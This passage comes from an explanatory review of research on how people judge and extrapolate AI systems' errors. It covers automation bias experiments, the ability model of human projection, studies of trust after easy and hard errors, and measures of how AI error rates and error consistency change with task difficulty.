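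Among people who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before, about 74% followed one in the 2008 experiment and about 20% did in this one, even though the simulated plants were similar. This difference suggests that the exact rates depend heavily on details of the task and the preparation, and that only the direction of the effects is likely to carry over to other work. Each participant also faced just one wrong diagnosis at the end, so each contributed a single success or failure.

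### Looking without seeing

A gap of five percentage points in the readings people opened seems small beside a fourfold difference in commission errors. Part of the explanation may be that people can open a reading without taking it in. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who had accepted it, 6 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA were right, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway.

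*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports this experiment again, along with an earlier one with 56 students. In the earlier experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Similarly, a record showing that a lawyer opened every cited case would not prove that the lawyer had compared the cases with the brief.

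The earlier experiment is also one of the few that varied how hard checking was. Participants could verify AFIRA's diagnoses of simple and moderately complex faults by looking at a few readings, and they opened nearly all of them. For the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. Participants checked these diagnoses less completely, especially in the group whose version of AFIRA did the most work for them. That group mainly left out the interventions. The experiment does not show what happens to people who learn on simple faults and then move to complex ones.

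With practice, participants also gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, while still opening most of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues see this as an improvement because it saved effort without harming diagnosis, and it is one as long as the same faults keep occurring. But a reviewer who learns in the same way to make only the checks that easy tasks require could drop one that harder tasks need. The experiment did not test this, since the plant had the same set of faults throughout.

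All of these people were students who worked with a simulated plant for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work such effects usually develop over months and years. The automation also failed much more often than a good system would, as in the factory game and the insect study. In the 2008 training, AFIRA missed one fault in five.

### What a warning is worth

Given the Berlin experiments, the 2010 review's claim that training does not prevent automation bias holds only if "prevent" means "eliminate". Of the 11 people who had experienced missed alarms in training, 2 still overlooked the next one. But training with failures greatly reduced the kinds of errors that people had practised on.

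They also show that a warning is a poor substitute for experience. All participants in the 2008 experiment were warned that AFIRA could fail, yet 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked its first miss. Because everyone was warned, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the warning helped at all.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) compares people who were warned that an AI system could make errors with people who were not. About 200 participants classified samples with the help of a system that gave biased advice, and those who had been warned beforehand took on less of its bias. Afterwards, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of the others. The two groups' estimates of the error rate, 24% and 21%, did not differ significantly.

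Instructions can therefore help, even if they cannot fully prevent automation bias. However, people's own reports of noticing errors do not show how many they caught. Reviewers also cannot learn where to look from a general warning. They can learn this from experiencing a failure, but what they learn may apply only to failures of that kind.

### When a strict error looks competent

Errors can also differ in how believable they are, even when they are equally large and easy to check. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's work. The mark was always wrong by 3 points. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague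 had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had.

The experimenters made the check as easy as possible, with a list that labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

grading gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0. The gap measures how much of an error remained after review, so it differs from a usual hit rate.

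| Average gap, in points | Mark said to come from a colleague | Mark said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For the harsh mark, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or about 22% of the gap under the human label, after statistical adjustment for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark. However, the average gap was larger for lenient marks under both labels, so teachers left more of the error uncorrected.

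Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), is that people take strictness as a sign of competence but give a lenient AI system no such credit. The evidence for this is mixed. After marking the work, the teachers rated the original grader, and in a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one. It is therefore hard to see how AI could have gained influence through its perceived ability. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive, partly because the teachers gave the ratings after seeing the marks.

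Familiarity with technology did not obviously protect teachers from the label's influence. The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were younger, held a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, but not among their counterparts. These comparisons are uncertain because the ranges of plausible effects overlap in some of them. Confidence with technology also differs from experience of an AI system's marking errors, which the experiment did not provide because each teacher saw only one mark and received no feedback on it.

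The result still matters for error models, because a reviewer may need to learn more than which tasks an AI system gets wrong. Teachers treated three-point errors differently depending on their direction and supposed source, even on similar work with the same checklist. If an AI grader became harsher on more demanding essays, teachers used to its lenient marks might be poorly prepared. Real essays also lack a list of correct and incorrect answers, and Goulas and colleagues expect that this ambiguity could either make teachers rely more on the AI or prompt them to judge more independently.

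## How people extrapolate from easy tasks to hard ones

When the law firm asks its AI system for a first appellate brief, the lawyer has only the system's record on short memos and a sense that briefs are harder to go on. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people fill this gap by reasoning about an AI system as they would about another person. Someone who gets an easy sum wrong is probably bad at maths, and someone who solves a hard problem can probably manage the easy ones. This reasoning works fairly well for people, but it can mislead if different tasks are hard for an AI system.

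### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux call this way of reasoning the ability model. It gives whoever does the tasks a single level of ability, θ, and each task a single level of difficulty, δ. An observer expects a success rate, *p*(θ, δ), that rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer knows each task's difficulty but must infer ability from successes and failures. A success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy. Standardised school tests use models with the same structure to estimate pupils' ability.

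Human projection enters through the difficulty. People have a good idea of how hard a task is for other people but a much poorer idea of how hard it is for an AI system, so they partly substitute one for the other:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a person correctly judges how hard tasks are for AI, and at 1, the person assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for AI as for people.

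Some results are much more informative than others, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reviewer thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system on 80% and 20%. The table shows what the reviewer should believe after a single result, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

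| Result seen | Probability that the system is strong | Expected success rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 24% |

Failure on an easy task lowers the reviewer's confidence so much because a weak system is ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. One easy success raises that confidence very little, but after 20 in a row the reviewer would be 98% sure that the system was strong and would expect it to succeed on 59% of hard tasks. A lawyer could become confident in a system's briefs this way without having seen one. The reasoning is valid if a system that is good at memos is also good at briefs, but the 20 memos are much weaker evidence if some systems are excellent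 at memos and poor at briefs.

The ability model also covers only how often a system fails. A lawyer who reasons this way will expect more errors in briefs than in memos, but has no reason to expect different kinds of error and may only look for more false citations. In the main experiments on extrapolation, people estimate how likely the AI is to succeed, so the results do not show whether they also expect new kinds of error on harder tasks.

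### Beliefs about 414 maths problems

To compare people's expectations with an AI system's performance, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, and gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the adults. However, it failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those that nearly everybody solved.

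In the experiment, participants tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that another solver had solved each one. The solver was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. With each additional point of human difficulty, the estimates fell by 0.65 points for a person and by 0.32 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success rate fell by only about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

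Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved around 80% at every difficulty level. A reviewer with these beliefs would check too little of the easy work and be too suspicious of the harder work. If an AI system does make more errors on tasks that people find harder, the same beliefs could be about right or even too optimistic.

Estimates of performance fell half as fast with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people only partly apply their expectations about humans to ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux looked separately at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's performance. This group's estimates for people fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People may think of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at maths.

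Another part of the experiment resembles what a reviewer does when moving to harder work. Participants estimated the chance that the AI system, or the person, would solve one of the ten hardest problems. They then saw the same system or person succeed or fail on a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and gave a new estimate for the first one. As the ability model predicts, success on a hard problem raised the estimates more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

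The effect of failures was modest, though. The easy and hard problems on which participants saw a failure were 68 points of difficulty apart on average. Based on the effect per point, an easy failure lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a hard failure did, and the estimate for a person by about 11 points more. For ChatGPT, the difference between hard and easy successes was about 13 points.

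Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also compare the problems directly. Failure on an easy problem reveals more about ability than failure on a hard one, but the easy problem has less in common with the hard problem the participant is considering. If people make this comparison, the two effects partly cancel, and errors in memos may affect a lawyer's expectations of briefs less than the ability model implies.

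People may also project their own reactions onto an AI system. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made economic decisions, for example about risk or sharing money, and then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a human user. On average, the predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Each participant's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict more accurately.

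These decisions depended on taste and had no right answers, so the experiment did not measure beliefs about errors. It does suggest that reviewers might judge how hard a task is for an AI system by how hard they find it themselves. Experience with AI may not correct this, although people can use a system without finding out where it went wrong.

### Sixty rounds of feedback

In a second experiment with the same maths problems, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether feedback corrects projection. They marked easy problems in blue and hard ones in green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants gave each of 60 problems, 30 of each colour, to either a person or the AI and found out whether their choice had succeeded. Then they decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

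The best decision was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would have yielded 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1.

In theory, someone who projects completely can never settle on the best split of tasks between people and AI. When the AI does better than people on hard problems, this person concludes that it has more general ability and so must be better at easy ones too. More feedback does not help, because the person always interprets it as evidence about that one general ability.

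The experimenters varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers on the screen. Others worked with a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to humans.

| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave everything to the AI | 34% | 15% |
| Chose the best split | 55% | 73% |

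More than half the participants found the best split even with the human-like AI, so most were not projecting completely. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants could tell from the colours and instructions which problems were at grade-school level and which at high-school level, and they always learned the result. In an earlier run with 309 people, Dreyfuss and Raux did not state the school levels. The black box again reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not lead more people to the best split, apparently because many misjudged which colour was harder for people.

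The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could by itself make them less willing to give it every task. The difference remained about 20 percentage points after adjusting for initial beliefs. Participants also had little reason to search for the best split, since giving every task to the AI lost them only about one correct answer in 20.

People can also remain too suspicious of AI. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, as with overly suspicious players in the factory game, someone who never gives the AI a task gets no evidence that would correct the suspicion. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that people generalise only to tasks close to those they have tried. If an AI system improves at tasks that a user avoids as unsafe, the user gains nothing. But if it improves at tasks on the edge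 of what the user already delegates, the user sees this and becomes more confident about neighbouring tasks too. On this assumption, a reviewer whose tasks get harder in small steps could apply some of what they learned at each step to the next, while one who jumps from memos to appellate briefs could apply little.

Expecting an AI system to resemble a person may be a sensible starting point, since most users know very little about how the system works or what it was trained on. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection a mistake. Someone who learned about each task separately would end up with more accurate beliefs but might take much longer to reach them. Projection misleads users less when the system tends to fail on the tasks that people find hard.

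### Generalising from one question to another

The maths experiments stayed within one subject, but Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across many. They define the human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), as a person's belief, after seeing how a model *f* answered question *x*′, that it will answer another question, *x*, correctly. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

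For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how the other would be answered, because they saw no connection between the two. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives little reason to expect correct arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used those pairs more often.

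When Vafa and colleagues applied the trained model to new pairs of questions, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their beliefs after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Its predictions for particular questions often fitted the ability model. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely raise people's confidence on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would probably lower it. Vafa and colleagues warn that this pattern does not hold everywhere.

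Reviewers may therefore extrapolate more when the new task looks related to the old one. A lawyer would probably see memos and briefs as closely related, so an AI's good record on memos could strongly affect what the lawyer expects of its briefs.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how people's extrapolation can make a more capable AI system less useful. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. A second model is equally good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

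Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 correct answers. The user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer loses more than a right one earns. In the factory game, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16, so the first model earns the user 4 dollars and the second loses 8.

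To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models with the beliefs that people would form about them. They scored each belief as follows, where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the belief that it will be right:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A larger α puts more weight on not trusting wrong answers. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure it is right. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when α was 1 and lowest when it was 99. Vafa and colleagues explain that short interactions with the larger models make people too optimistic about what else the models can do.

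The difference for the cautious user was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest with 0.392. At this setting the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. These scores imply that people would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. So people could hardly anticipate either model's errors, despite GPT-4's greater ability. The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates, based on 500 pairs of questions for each model, so a gap of 0.013 is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse.

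### How beliefs carry over to the next task

Biswas and colleagues found that participants adjusted their expectations at only about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. They also examined what happened when people changed tasks. The 240 participants did three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The simulated AI system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants saw the correct answer after each round and repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

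People carried over part of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Part of this could reflect differences in people's general optimism about AI, which the 3-point estimate adjusts for.

Stronger evidence comes from the random order of the tasks, because general optimism cannot explain why participants who had just worked with a more accurate AI started the next task with higher expectations. They carried over their impression of the AI's performance, since its actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference once the analysis controlled for what they believed at the end of that task.

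Suppose one reviewer finishes the easy tasks 90% confident in the AI system and another finishes them 60% confident. At the rates Biswas and colleagues found, the first would start the hard tasks 9 to 13 points more confident than the second. If the system is poor at the hard tasks, the first reviewer starts further from the truth and then corrects the mistake slowly.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict, because participants knew they were dealing with the same AI system and could reasonably infer something about its performance on one task from its performance on another. Participants also switched between unrelated tasks, rather than moving to harder versions of the same task. Carry-over may be stronger from memos to briefs, which look more alike than grammar and travel planning do.

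In each round, participants could answer the question themselves or let the AI answer. They chose the AI more often when they thought it was likely to be right, and less often when they felt confident in their own ability.

Harder tasks could lower a reviewer's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. Suppose a reviewer relies on the AI half the time, then moves to harder work and both kinds of confidence fall by 20 points. The effects that Biswas and colleagues estimated imply that the reviewer would still rely on the AI about 48% of the time. So someone who correctly expects an AI to do worse on harder tasks may rely on it nearly as much as before. This calculation assumes that reviewing someone else's answer works like choosing who should answer, which the experiment did not test.

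### Whether errors on easy tasks do more damage

According to the ability model, an error on an easy task should damage people's trust more than an error on a hard one. Two experiments by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) support this. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. Participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence, and their overall performance suffered. It made little difference whether the aid had missed targets or raised false alarms.

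This is one of the few results in which experience on easy trials changed how people used a machine on hard ones, and the change was harmful. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about the aid's limitations so they could better judge when it was more accurate than they were.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey, then two useless ones. Some participants saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and others saw odd ones. For example, when a parent had asked which brand of car seat to buy, the understandable mistake was explaining where to install the seat, and the odd one was discussing brands of baby food.

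Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but the odd answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's accuracy 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen odd answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. The chatbot, Dewey, picks from a stock of answers that people have already checked, and most of its answers are useful, so an odd mismatch is weak evidence of its general quality.

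The lawyer may react to false citations in the same way. Few human lawyers would cite a case that does not exist, so the error looks like incompetence, and the lawyer may come to distrust even the parts of a brief that the system does well. Omitting a relevant authority is a mistake a good human lawyer could make, so it may damage trust less, even though it can do more harm.

Anthis and colleagues expected that errors on easy tasks would reduce people's use of AI more than errors on hard tasks, but found no significant difference. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw eight new diagrams and, for each one, bid for the chance to have the tool draw it from their own description. They would earn 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

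People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, errors on simple diagrams hurt ratings significantly more than errors on complex ones.

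Bids may be too insensitive a measure. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the average bids imply success chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had watched the tool succeed on 90%, 70% and 50% of diagrams. The implied chance therefore fell by only 12 percentage points when the tool's success rate fell by 40, perhaps partly because success also depended on the participant's own description. Bids that responded so weakly to the number of errors could easily fail to show a smaller effect of where the errors occurred.

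To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well the AI's pattern of success and failure fits what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and cannot do. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it does arithmetic extremely well and nothing else, but people rely on it because they know this. Errors on easy tasks may therefore do little damage if people can quickly see the pattern, which takes fewer examples when the errors fit their expectations.

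The pattern of errors in this experiment was easy to see, and probably about equally clear to both groups, because participants watched the diagrams in order of difficulty, with all the errors among either the simplest or the most complex. Anthis and colleagues propose further experiments in which the errors depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels. A reviewer may find errors even harder to see, since a brief with a missing authority can look exactly like a sound one.

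People's familiarity with AI may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The finding needs confirmation, but it suggests that surprise at easy errors may fade as people gain experience with AI systems that make them, which few people had in 2006.

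The average bids also don't show what people concluded about the new diagrams. If both groups had learned the pattern perfectly, participants who saw errors on simple diagrams should have bid little for simple new diagrams and a lot for complex ones, and the other group should have done the reverse. Two of the eight new diagrams were easy, four were of medium difficulty and two were hard, so the average bid could be the same in both groups despite their opposite conclusions. It would also be the same if nobody had noticed where the errors were.

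The paper's appendix shows that participants expected the more complex new diagrams to take more attempts, but it does not report how much they bid for each one. If the bids for simple and complex diagrams differed between the groups, participants had learned where the tool failed and applied this to new tasks. Otherwise, they had only formed a general impression of how good the tool was.

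## How AI errors change as tasks get harder

The invented figures for the lawyer's memos and briefs were based on the assumption that harder work changes both the error rate and the mix of errors. AI systems do tend to make more errors on tasks that people find harder, although how many more depends on the subject and on what makes the task hard. There is less evidence about the mix, because few researchers sort an AI system's errors by both kind and difficulty. They have mostly measured whether a system declines to answer or answers wrongly, and whether it repeats one mistake or makes a different one each time.

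### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors

Two recent studies suggest that the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI system.

In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how well video models and people predicted whether two objects would touch in 1,200 short simulated scenes. Each clip stopped early, and about 100 people judged each scene. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, and people were right 74.2% of the time. But the model's answer differed from the majority of people on 26.4% of the scenes, while two random halves of the people differed from each other on only 4.8%. The correlation between a scene's difficulty for people and its difficulty for the model was 0.38, so human difficulty accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the model's difficulty.

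The model did about 12 points better than people on scenes with linked objects and about 10 points worse on scenes with dominoes. On the scenes that most people got wrong, people were right 31% of the time and the model 50%, the rate expected from guessing. It would therefore be a mistake to expect the model to fail on the same scenes as people, or to rely on its answers there. These were vision models with a small added classifier, not chatbots, so the figures may not hold for a system that drafts text.

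Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, studied language models on exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known from trials. They treated 21 models as if they were a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for them with the Rasch model:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This is a specific form of Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model, where θ is the ability of the model taking the exam and β is the difficulty of the question. The researchers then compared β with how difficult the question was for students.

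| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for students | Solved by over 90% of models: all questions | Solved by over 90% of models: hardest third for students | Failed by most models: easiest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
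| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because the models did so well. Questions that nearly every model solves reveal little about which questions are harder for models. The other columns show that questions harder for humans still tended to be harder for models. In every exam, the share of questions that were easy for the models was lower among those hardest for humans than among all questions. The difference was only 5 percentage points in medicine but between 13 and 23 points in the other exams.

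The last column matters most to a reviewer. Hardly any of the questions that students found easy were answered wrongly by most of the models, so human projection would seldom have led people to overlook an easy question that models in general fail. It would mainly have led them to expect too many errors on hard questions. Any one model can still fail an easy question that the others solve. GPT-5 got between 2% and 8% of the questions wrong, depending on the exam, and the table does not show how hard those questions were for students.

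Human judgement was a much better guide to model accuracy in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists answered questions in their own subfields and rated how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 20% of the time, and the accuracy of the 15 language models ranged from 14% to 26%. The models did worse on questions that the specialists rated as harder and better on questions that the specialists rated as more feasible. The models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence were not consistently related to their accuracy.

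The specialists' own accuracy also rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80% on those they considered most feasible. The ratings may match the models' accuracy partly because of question format. The models did worse when they had to give a number than when they could choose from a list, and specialists may have rated numerical questions as less feasible. Sehwag and colleagues do not separate the effect of format from that of feasibility.

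Much of the disagreement between these studies probably arises because their tasks are hard for different reasons. A medical exam question can be hard for students because few of them remember the relevant fact, but a language model that has learned the fact from textbooks can supply it. The result of a new experiment can be hard for both people and models to predict because existing knowledge does not settle it. A lawyer's sense of how hard an appellate brief is may be a poor guide to the AI system's errors if the difficulty comes from drawing on hundreds of obscure cases, but it should be a better guide if the difficulty comes from unsettled law.

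### From no answer to a wrong answer

An AI system can fail by refusing to answer or by answering wrongly, but a reviewer needs skill only to detect the wrong answers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that a single correctness score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure, and that whether a refusal is acceptable depends on what the user needs.

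Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, using 15 phrasings for each kind of question. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

When the earliest models failed, they often gave an avoidant response. Developers then made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The newer models were correct more often, but they also gave more wrong answers, because avoidance shrank faster than correctness grew. By GPT-4 it had almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues describe the change with the share of failures that are wrong answers:

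incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong. A new model answers 65 correctly, declines 2 and gets 33 wrong. The new model is much more accurate, but the reviewer has 13 more wrong answers to find.

Avoidance would be most useful if it increased with difficulty, because reviewers would then get a warning where errors are most common. Zhou and colleagues found such an increase in only a few cases, and it was weak. As questions got harder, wrong answers usually increased faster than avoidant ones. The participants who checked the models' answers could recognise that a question was hard, but they did not reject more answers to hard questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training contributed to the loss of avoidance, because it usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

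These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues found almost no difficulty level at which errors were unlikely, but in the exam results, models in general rarely fail questions that students find easy. Stability has improved too, at least in the strongest models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with reliability across slightly different versions of the same instruction. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 scored 96% on accuracy and 88% on reliability, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83% and 40%.

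Models still give plausible wrong answers, however. In SciPredict, an AI judge classified the models' wrong answers and found unjustified certainty in about 44% of them on average. It also found faulty logic in 87% and factual errors, such as invented information, in 80%. A single answer could contain several kinds of error. Sehwag and colleagues break these figures down by model and not by difficulty, so the figures do not show whether the errors on the hardest questions were of a different kind.

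A reviewer may see little sign that a task has become harder for an AI system. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage, typically about 37 words long, left the correct answer unchanged but lowered the models' accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. The models also tended to rate the problems with the added passage as easier.

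When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 51%. But the models gave an explanation almost as often as before (92% instead of 93%), and the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often (85% instead of 86%). A reviewer who looked for missing explanations or contradictions would have found hardly any more of them, although the number of errors had grown by a third. Akimitsu did not give the problems to people, so it is unclear whether the extra passage would also have made them harder for a human economist.

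### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In the factory game, all players eventually learned where Marvin erred if its errors stayed inside a simple boundary, but only about half did when some errors also fell outside it. A reviewer's chance of learning the errors on harder tasks therefore depends on how regular those errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a related property by giving AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They split a model's error into two parts:

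error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then calculated the share of the total error that comes from scatter, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions ÷ sum of error over all questions

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its average answer is right and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

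The measure is easiest to follow for a task that a model either passes or fails. If a pass scores 0, a failure scores 1, and the model fails in a proportion *q* of its attempts, its average score is *q*. Bias² is then *q*², variance is *q*(1 − *q*), and they add up to the error rate, *q*. Hägele and colleagues scored programs similarly, recording a pass or failure for each automated test.

Two hypothetical systems, each with an error rate of 10% over ten tasks, show why the split matters to a reviewer. The first always fails one task and never fails the others. Its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each task one time in ten, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. A reviewer can learn to distrust the first system on the task it always fails, but can't predict from the task when the second will fail. Running the second system again will usually expose its error,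 because the two answers will differ, while the first system will repeat its mistake.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, and a larger share of their error there came from inconsistency. Within a single question, a model's longer attempts were also more inconsistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

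Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest questions. As model size increased, the inconsistent share of the error fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. A reviewer who judges a newer, larger model by its record on easy tasks could therefore overestimate how regular its errors are on hard ones.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the mix of errors changes with difficulty, but it groups errors by whether they recur, not by what is wrong with them. A false citation or a missing authority could fall into either group. Difficulty here means how long a model reasons, which may not match how hard people find the question.

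*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern may come from the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The scatter would then reveal little about the models. That matters for predictions about future AI systems, the hot mess paper's main subject, but less for a reviewer, who faces scattered errors whatever their cause.

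*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with almost no error could still have a very high error-incoherence, because the measure is only a proportion of total error. This is a good reason not to compare models by that number alone, but the objection has less force for hard tasks, where total error is large. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a reviewer who knew that a system's errors were inconsistent would still not know what those errors looked like.

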